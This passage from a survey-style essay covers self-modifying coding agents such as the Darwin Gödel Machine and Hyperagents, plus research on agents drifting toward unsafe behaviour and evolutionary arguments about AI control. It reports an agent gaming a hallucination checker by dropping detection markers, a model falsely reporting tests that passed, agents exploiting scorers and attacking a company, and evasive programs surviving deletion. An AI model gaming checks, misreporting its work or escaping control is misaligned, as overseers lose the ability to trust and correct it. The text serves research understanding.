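A search could still exploit its measure of interestingness when a language model replaces a formula. The measure also becomes harder to inspect, because nobody can directly read what the model rewards. OMNI-EPIC's judge evaluates a task from its description and code before any agent has tried it, so an elaborate description could get a trivial task approved.

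There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only 1. Either the generator rarely proposes dull tasks or the judge accepts them too readily, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

OMNI-EPIC's main measure of progress has a similar weakness. It builds on ANNECS, a measure introduced in Enhanced POET that counts the new challenges a system creates and solves, but includes only tasks that a language model also judges interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher on this count than a version without the judge. The comparison is partly circular, because only the full system had already used a language model to filter out uninteresting tasks.

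Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 participants whether agents had completed their tasks, and the answers matched the program's own success tests only 72.7% of the time. The comparison didn't cover whether the tasks were interesting, but it shows how often a model-written check can differ from human judgement. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is less open to reward hacking than the reward, since agents don't train on it. However, the test still determines which tasks count as solved, and later tasks build on those. If it wrongly passes an agent that only appears to have crossed a bridge, the program may then design harder bridges for that agent.

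A model with good taste could still throw away useful stepping stones if it applies much the same taste every time. On Picbreeder, the route to the skull went through a crescent and a doughnut, which somebody had to find worth keeping. Many people with different tastes made those choices, and at least one of them might have saved an image that a single model would discard.

### Returning to familiar ideas

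Language models also tend to repeat themselves unless something steers them away from their earlier output. Faldor and colleagues tested this by removing the archive, so that the generator no longer received earlier tasks. They used a model that places similar texts close together to convert the tasks to points on a map, then counted how many cells of the map each version reached. Over three runs per version, the full system covered significantly more cells than the version without an archive. It also covered more than the version without the interest judge, which suggests that the judge increases variety. This is better evidence than the progress count because the map doesn't depend on the judge's decisions, but the cell count measures only how different the tasks are.

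Even with the archive, some parts of the map filled up with variations on one idea, such as fetching an object in different settings or under different time limits. The generator's prompt includes only a small selection of similar tasks, because the whole archive wouldn't fit. Faldor and colleagues searched online for their environments and found no exact matches, but they can't rule out that the model was reproducing something close to its training data.

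Training towards a score can narrow the range further. In a later stage of the Sodarace work, Lehman and colleagues trained a language model on the evolved walkers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for designing walkers that suited particular terrain. In early trials, the model tended to settle on a single design that did reasonably well on some of the terrains, so the researchers chose terrains that no single walker could handle, such as a low tunnel and a high wall. The model then learned to produce different walkers for different terrains, but usually only one for each, although its training data contained tens of thousands of working designs.

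## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other people's problems, but it doesn't change the program that runs its search. Since 2025, researchers have applied a similar loop to coding agents, which use a language model to write and edit software. A coding agent is also software, so it can edit its own code.

Programs that modify themselves are much older than language models. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. It relied heavily on its user to judge the results and discard unproductive rules. Ren and colleagues divide a modern agent into a trained model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than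 changes to the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and Group-Evolving Agents rewrite the scaffold without retraining the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, because even an obviously useful tool may confuse an agent in a different setting. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change instead, and keeps an archive of the resulting agents.

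The search starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and another for viewing a file or overwriting the whole of it. The program then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** Agents with high scores and few working offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the logs of its own test results and suggests one new feature.
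3. **Write the change.** The parent receives its suggestion as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows basic competence, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. **Keep or discard.** The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit software, even if it scores worse than its parent.

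The last step is a minimal criterion like the ones in POET. It removes agents that can no longer edit code, because they can't produce offspring.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, with one new agent per round. The task counts in step 4 are for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems from real Python projects. Polyglot has smaller problems in several programming languages, and its tests stopped at 60 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the changes. It also powered the agents on SWE-bench, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them on Polyglot.

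Many of the changes improved how agents edit files. Zhang and colleagues show two attempts at a tool for changing part of a file. One attempt offered three editing modes and cancelled any edit that altered the file too much. The other replaced a piece of text only if it occurred exactly once in the file. The agent with this simpler tool became the ancestor of many later improvements. Other agents learned to make several attempts at a task and use a second call to a language model to choose the best one.

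Two ancestors of the agent that scored highest on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### What the archive and self-modification add

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The first had no archive and always modified the latest agent that still worked. The second had the starting agent write every change, so better coding skills never fed back into the search. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

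| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Removing the archive lowered scores the most, because one bad change then became the starting point for everything that followed. Self-modification added about 10 percentage points on each benchmark. It also seems to have made the changes more reliable. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change.

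The final scores are somewhat inflated, because the search picked its best agent using the same tasks that produced the score. On the whole of Polyglot, most of which the search had not used, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, compared with 38.0% on the small set used in the search. That is still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%. Three runs on the small set averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain did not come from a single lucky run.

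Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having practised on it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only a little more than one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot agent's small lead suggests that some of them mainly helped o3-mini.

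The SWE-bench scores have since become harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified, published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The comparison between versions is more reliable than the scores, because every version was run on the same tests and Polyglot gives the same ranking. But a search that uses faulty tests to select agents also favours any behaviour that happens to pass those tests.

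Zhang and colleagues call the search open-ended because it can branch from any agent in the archive. It is still a directed search by the definition used for AlphaEvolve, because it has the fixed goal of a higher benchmark score. They acknowledge that the goal is fixed and suggest that a later version could invent its own tasks.

### An agent that defeated the check on invented tool use

Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different goal, and one of the resulting agents got a perfect score without solving the problem.

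When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a very long input, it sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without using any tool. In one case it reported that six tests had run and passed, although none had run. This is a serious fault in a coding agent, because readers of the report would think the software worked. Zhang and colleagues wanted the search to produce an agent that didn't do this.

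They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, which they considered enough because the fault tended to show up in all tasks or none. Each task was worth up to two points. An agent earned the first point if its log contained no invented tool use. Only then could it earn the rest, by using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues detected made-up tool calls using special markers, which the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in text the model wrote, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers, and hid the checking code from them while the agents modified themselves.

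After 150 rounds, two agents stood out:

- **Agent 96** scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and it used them to find and remove invented tool calls from the model's text. This didn't necessarily stop the model from inventing them, but it dealt with the real problem.
- **Agent 114** scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool use in another format. The checker looked for markers and found none, so it reported no invented tool use, although the problem remained.

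Zhang and colleagues identify the trick from the recorded code change, which they print in full, but they don't say what first made them look. A perfect score after two changes would have been a reason to, much as Feldt became suspicious when his aircraft brakes worked almost at once.

The code change broke an explicit instruction and received the highest possible score. This doesn't show that the model was trying to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which could be ordinary tidying up. But selection favours a high-scoring change whether it is a deliberate trick or an accident.

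According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see the checking code, but they give no rates, so it isn't clear how much hiding the code helped. Agent 114 gamed the check even though it evolved while the code was hidden. It didn't need to read or alter the checker, because its own code wrote the log that the checker read. Recording tool calls with code outside the agent's reach would have blocked this trick.

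The program that deleted its target files in Schulte and colleagues' experiment exploited a similar weakness. In both cases, the researchers wrote a fixed scoring rule, but the candidates could change the evidence it used.

### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model follows hand-written instructions for reading the logs and suggesting a change, and the agent can't edit those instructions. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at another skill, such as writing poems, wouldn't make it better at editing its own code.

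*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single editable program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instructions amount to one sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. It also has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining.

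They kept the archive and tested the system on three kinds of task, with five runs of each method. In coding, it did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% in the earlier work.

The other two tasks tested whether the method worked outside coding. In paper review, the agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, and a reinforcement learning program used that function to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions for walking forward, but in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores after 100 rounds.

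| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. A better baseline is an evolved agent that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant on either task. The result is still useful because the search didn't need the adaptation that people had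 to make for the older system.

In the robot test, Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump. The hand-adapted system often got stuck at a local optimum, producing rewards that made the robot stand tall.

#### Learning how to improve

The meta agents also added features that nobody had asked for. Some built systems to track scores across generations. Others gave themselves a memory that stored explanations and plans as well as results. In one entry, an agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh. In a later entry, the agent recorded that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and blamed this on an earlier change that had gone too far. It then set out explicit grounds for rejection.

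Zhang and colleagues tested whether such additions would help with an unfamiliar task by moving evolved hyperagents to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. They measured improvement as the best new agent's test score minus the starting agent's score.

The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0, compared with 0.630 for the evolved ones. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620 and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so the benefit came almost entirely from the improvement procedure.

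Again, the starting agent scored zero because it got the answer format wrong. The advantage also shrank when Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing and ran the search for 200 rounds. The median score was then 0.640 when starting from evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evolved improvement procedures helped the search progress sooner in a new field, but there is little evidence that they led to better final results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds and that they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up.

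#### Who gets to reproduce

In these experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed outside the agents' control. It gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *a* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children the agent already has. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total. Suppose the archive contains four agents, so that *m* is 0.40:

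| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.15 | 19% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 32% |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | 34% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 15% |

Agent C is the likeliest parent despite its modest score, because nobody has tried building on it yet.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the agents rewrite the selection rule too. In every run, the agents soon introduced a version of a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options, which was very likely in the language model's training data. With the agents' rewritten rules, the median score across paper review and robot reward design was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random selection and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment shows that agents can edit part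 of the search that produces them, though they didn't do it better than people.

#### The safety discussion

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in isolated containers without general internet access and limited its time, memory and computing power. They kept the test tasks out of the agents' reach and published the experiment logs. They point out that hiding the test tasks prevents an agent from copying the answers, but doesn't prevent it from gaming the scores used during the search.

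Zhang and colleagues warn that more capable versions of their agents might change faster than people can check them, exploit weaknesses in the evaluator, or reproduce human prejudices more consistently than humans do. An agent that predicts conference decisions, for example, learns whatever biases those decisions contain. They recommend human oversight and varied, regularly updated tests, but expect safeguards such as isolation to become less reliable.

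The researchers write that they kept the evaluator and the selection rule fixed partly for safety and to prevent gaming. But they also propose letting later systems edit the selection rule, the evaluation procedure, the environment in which the code runs and eventually the hardware. An agent that could edit its own evaluation could give itself a perfect score without a trick like agent 114's.

### Sharing improvements between agents

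In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns only from its own lineage. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses two parents at a time and gives each the records of both, including code changes and a failed task. A useful tool can then spread between branches.

Parents are chosen by a score, which is an agent's performance multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty is measured as in novelty search, with the list of tasks an agent has solved as its behaviour descriptor. An agent with a performance of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, so it ranks below one with a performance of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.09, which scores 0.15.

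Weng and colleagues compared this system with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same number of agents. The best group-evolved agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 56.7% for the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same language models. But they switched to a stronger model partway through, so self-modification does not explain all of the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench.

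Sharing may also make the results harder to check. The best SWE-bench agent drew on 17 earlier agents, and the changes that led to it added 9,663 lines of code. Weng and colleagues warn that such systems may become difficult to understand. They tracked useful tools as these spread from branch to branch, but a harmful change could spread the same way.

### What the agents could not change

| System | What agents could edit | Language model | Evaluator | Isolation |
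|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | their own tools and working methods | never retrained | fixed tasks and scoring | sandbox with time limits and limited network access |
| Hyperagents | the same, plus the improvement procedure | never retrained | fixed tasks and scoring | containers with no general internet access |
| Group-Evolving Agents | their own tools and working methods | never retrained, but researchers switched to a stronger one | fixed tasks and scoring | sandbox |

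Keeping parts of the system fixed rules out some kinds of surprise. A Darwin Gödel Machine run, for example, leaves the model's trained-in knowledge and habits unchanged. But the search can change the instructions an agent gives the model, the tools it offers and the results it passes on, all of which also affect the agent's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. They monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and could trace each change through the archive. But none of the three systems selected agents for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so a change that raised the score but weakened refusals would have counted as an improvement.

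### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether agents become less safe as they update themselves. They coined the term "misevolution" for changes that take a self-updating agent in an unintended and possibly harmful direction. They found it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe after storing memories of earlier tasks. Others introduced security flaws when they created tools or reused existing ones.

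A tester who repeats a harmful request might notice that an agent's memories have made it more willing to help. The same test may miss a security flaw in a tool the agent has built, because the agent may behave exactly as before until somebody exploits the flaw.

To measure the effect of memory, the experiments in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keep the language model fixed and change only the stored experience. In one, agents practise ordinary household tasks in a simulation and then receive a separate set of harmful instructions. In another, they practise navigating websites and then receive harmful requests in a browser. The experiments measure the attack success rate, which is how often the harmful requests work. A higher rate after practice would suggest that the memory is the cause, since nothing else about the agent has changed. The experiments cover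 both memories built in advance and memories that agents update as they work.

Agents can also store what they learn as skills, which are reusable procedures for later tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, examined whether an unsafe procedure could survive in such a skill after the request that led to it had gone. They used 525 tasks in 25 episodes. Each episode worked as follows:

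1. The agent received malicious tasks alternating with related harmless ones, and could save skills from both.
2. The researchers cleared the session but kept the skills.
3. The agent received three harmless tasks in a new session.

Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 tested combinations of agent and skill-saving method, and in 15 of them the agents went on to cause harm during the harmless tasks. To cause harm this way, an agent had to save an unsafe procedure, retrieve it later and follow it. In the other six combinations, agents saved unsafe procedures but either did not retrieve them or did not follow them.

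Mao and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from saving and reusing skills. That is true of the harm in the new session, where nobody asked for anything malicious. But the unsafe procedures came from malicious tasks that the researchers supplied, so the experiment shows that bad behaviour can persist but not that it arises during ordinary work. Mao and colleagues propose checking each skill both when an agent saves it and when it retrieves it.

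*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that agents can also pick up bad habits without malicious requests.

In this 2026 report's experiments, agents built on most of the models tested used their stored histories to find shortcuts that raised their scores but harmed the interests of the people they were meant to serve.

The same report also contains evidence that self-modification does not always make agents less safe. Its researchers tested agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that stores information in six formats. The agents modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, and their safety scores did not fall as the researchers had expected. The tests covered only a few open-source models, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial ones. What an agent stores and how it later uses that information may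 matter more than whether it can modify itself.

In the studies of memory and skills, agents had somewhere to store their experience from the start. Some hyperagents instead built a memory that their designers had neither supplied nor requested. Someone designing a safety check around the starting agent would have had no reason to include memory, because that agent had none.

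## How the goals of evolved agents depart from their designers' aims

Agents that learn can acquire aims that nobody planned, as well as unplanned tools such as the memory a hyperagent builds for itself. Ecoffet and colleagues explain how such aims arise by distinguishing what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue.

### Three levels of incentive

The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including wishes the designer may never state. For example, somebody who wants a useful robot also wants one that doesn't hurt people. The explicit incentives are the selection pressures the designer writes into the program. Agent incentives are whatever the evolved agents in effect work towards. Nobody writes these down, and they arise only if the search produces agents that can themselves learn.

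Suppose a warehouse owner wants robots that carry parcels without endangering the staff. Her engineers don't know how to design them, so they run an open-ended search in a simulator. A robot may reproduce if it delivers at least one parcel and finishes with charge left in its battery, and the search favours robots that take unfamiliar routes. The robots learn as they work, and evolution shapes what they find rewarding. The charging stations are the only bright objects in the simulator, so robots that find light rewarding quickly learn where to recharge and leave more offspring.

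The rule for reproducing doesn't mention people, so a robot that races past workers' ankles can reproduce as much as a careful one. This is a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. The attraction to light is a gap between the explicit incentives and the agent's own. This second gap can't show up in the simulator, because heading for the light there also keeps a robot charged. In the real warehouse, the sun shines through a window, and a robot parks beneath the window until its battery runs out.

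| Level | Warehouse robots | Biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | useful robots that hurt nobody | beneficial general intelligence (assumed for the argument) |
| Explicit incentives | deliver a parcel, keep some charge, take a new route | survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentives | go towards light | hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

A penalty for near misses would make the robots more careful but leave them attracted to windows, while adding windows to the simulator would remove the attraction without making them more careful. Ecoffet and colleagues class the missing rule about people as a specification problem and the attraction to windows as a robustness problem, meaning that behaviour goes wrong when the surroundings change. There is also an assurance problem, because engineers who examine the robot's network may not be able to tell what goal the robot is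 pursuing or whether it would resist being switched off.

### When the reward is a guess

In directed search, the explicit incentive usually rewards what the designer wants. An engineer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more often a guess about what will encourage invention. The warehouse engineers are guessing that a variety of routes will lead to good carriers, and that those carriers will be safe. Either guess could be wrong even if the program does exactly what they told it to.

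A reward written to describe the goal directly can also fail, as Krcah found when he rewarded height and got a motionless tower. But he could compare the tower with his formula and see what he had left out. If a search that rewards unfamiliar routes produces reckless warehouse robots, its rule gives engineers much less help in finding the mistake, because it never described a good robot. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that this may make safety harder to achieve in open-ended search, though they don't measure how much harder.

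### Evolution as a case study

Biological evolution had no designer, but Ecoffet and colleagues analyse it as if somebody had started it to create a beneficial general intelligence. They choose this aim because some researchers hope to create general intelligence with a search modelled on evolution.

Evolution produced human intelligence even though the explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Humans don't devote their lives to having as many descendants as possible. They have drives that tended to make their ancestors reproduce, but people can now satisfy those drives without reproducing. Birth control, for example, lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Hunger kept people alive when food was scarce, but Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Those deaths are a robustness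 failure, because drives that helped people survive in one environment can harm them in another.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that this departure may be the valuable part of open-ended search. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people can also use it to question their own desires and to build institutions that serve other ends. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would get rid of love, justice and creativity as inefficient. They therefore argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humanity going beyond what evolution rewarded. A designer who held agents to their explicit incentives might prevent the outcome the search was meant to produce. Much AI safety research, by contrast, tries to keep an agent's incentives in line with the ones its designers chose.

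The example looks favourable partly because of the aim assigned to evolution. If the imaginary designer had wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would be a failure. Humans are also judging the result by human values, which evolution produced too. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. A designer who cared about the other mammals might not call human intelligence beneficial.

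### Can a capable agent pursue any goal?

The main opposing argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong. The thesis is that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. The standard example is a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips that takes over the planet's resources to make more of them. The machine may understand that paperclips are trivial, but this gives it no reason to stop. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the thesis has relatively strong philosophical support.

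Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal. The thesis doesn't require agents to keep the goal their search rewarded, so human behaviour is compatible with it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but some people give up having children to work for justice, and others lose everything to heroin.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what kind of agent the search will produce. In the paperclip argument, the agent holds firmly to one objective, so even a small error in that objective could be disastrous. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent more like a person, with drives that only roughly match what the search rewarded and the ability to reflect on them. Its departure from its designers' aims is welcome only if that reflection leads the agent to good goals. They think this is more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that some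 ethical rules are objectively true, because rational agents might then converge on the same moral judgements.

But philosophers dispute moral realism, and an agent could recognise a moral truth without caring about it. Human reflection also draws on sympathy and upbringing, which an evolved robot may lack. So although people sometimes behave better than their incentives encourage, a designer can't count on an agent to do the same. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying how human morality evolved and which conditions produce cooperative agents in artificial worlds.

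### Foxes, bees and toads

People have been trying to redirect the products of evolution for thousands of years. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs long before the experiment with tame foxes. Interventions in whole ecologies have often gone worse. Ecoffet and colleagues mention Australia's cane toads and an attempt to increase honey production that led to "killer bees".

People chose which foxes would be parents, so they could correct a mistake in the next generation, but they could not do this with the toads, which bred on their own once they were loose.

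Control over breeding can also lapse. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that returned to the wild, warns that domestication is not always one-way. Boudry and Friederich note that most house cats choose their own mates, which is why biologists often consider them only partly domesticated.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, applies a similar distinction to software. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment in which whatever spreads persists.

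Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example. A replicator needn't be intelligent to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

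The summary also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary programs and 10 evasive ones are copying themselves without permission. In each round, every program makes one copy of itself, then the operators delete 90% of the ordinary programs but only 40% of the evasive ones. After one round, 200 ordinary programs and 12 evasive ones remain, so the evasive share has risen from about 1% to about 6%.

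| After round | Ordinary programs | Evasive programs | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 26% |
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 68% |

Operators who looked only at the total number of programs would see it fall from 1,010 to 25 and think they were succeeding, even though the number of evasive programs would be growing by a fifth each round.

Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be absolute and complete. Slightly less control would have been enough here, since the evasive programs would have declined too if the operators had deleted 60% of them. But the operators have to delete every variant faster than it reproduces, including variants that haven't appeared yet, so a deletion rate that is enough today may not be enough later.

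According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues write in PNAS that the breeder scenario, in which people select which AI systems reproduce, is less likely to end in catastrophe but still isn't safe. Farmers select cows for milk and plants for larger fruit, and neither trait helps the organism escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or get out of their control. AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms, because they can pass on what they have learned and borrow code from other lineages instead of relying on useful mutations.

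A fox breeder decides both whether the animals reproduce and what they should become. The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to this breeder scenario, since its researchers fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parents. Novelty search fits less well, because the person running it controls reproduction and can stop it at any time but doesn't select for any particular trait. Someone running an open-ended search gives up much of a breeder's control over what evolves.

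In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a published response, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction useful but say that regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to cover whether the whole system around a model has become able to evolve, not only what the model can do.

### Can selection keep AI tame?

Boudry and Friederich developed their more optimistic view in response to Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

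- Individuals differ.
- Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.
- Offspring inherit the traits that make the difference.

AI systems developed in a competitive market meet all three conditions for natural selection, which tends to favour selfishness. Hendrycks therefore expects natural selection to produce AI systems with undesirable traits, even if humans oversee their development.

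Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. The conditions don't depend on who does the selecting or why. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion follows only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

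They add that AI development also differs from natural selection because engineers redesign systems in large leaps and share improvements between lineages. Müller and colleagues consider this sharing dangerous because it speeds up evolution. Both could be right, since shared code might speed up change while weakening the slow competition between lineages that tends to produce selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich hold that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. For example, an army could breed AI systems to be lethal while fully controlling their reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. Advanced AI systems might also escape human control and then plan their own development, in which case selection wouldn't be blind either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*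 (2026) uses the term "agent-directed evolution" when agents control where the search effort goes. The hyperagents that rewrote their own rule for choosing parents are a small example.

#### Could deception build up unnoticed?

An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich call this argument nearly circular, because an agent with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. They say natural selection could produce such deception only if the deception built up over many generations and the designers failed to select against it effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

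Ofria's experiment in Avida gives some reason for concern, since lineages that only appeared to copy themselves slowly in his test spread over many generations and got around his first correction. The comparison with breeding isn't exact, because the organisms copied themselves and Ofria only removed the ones he didn't want. He eventually solved the problem, but copying speed is much easier to track than deception.

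Boudry published a commentary in PNAS on the evolvable AI paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their visible behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 200 tasks has about a 98% chance of missing it.

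In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders judged dogs the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That record is reassuring about common faults but less so about rare ones, because a dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it, while a company can run the same flawed agent in thousands of places at once.

#### Do AI systems have goals of their own?

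Boudry thinks the larger mistake is to use the word "goal" both for the lasting drives of an animal and for the narrow target of a program. In biology, successful deception benefits the deceiver or its genes, which leave more copies as a result. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He sees its apparent deception as an imitation of human behaviour, though he accepts that the imitation can be worrying enough.

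This argument is weaker for systems that rewrite their own code. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got its perfect score by defeating the checker, and a high score made an agent more likely to become a parent. Misleading the evaluator could therefore help a lineage spread, even if none of its agents had goals.

Agents can also do serious harm without a drive to survive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had bred these agents to be selfish, but a strong interest in their score seems to have been enough to lead them to attack.

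*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive rather than domineering. But it warns that even successful domestication could produce sycophantic systems, which please their users by confirming unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions. The explicit incentives again differ from the ideal objective, because a designer who wants to help people may end up rewarding whatever pleases them.

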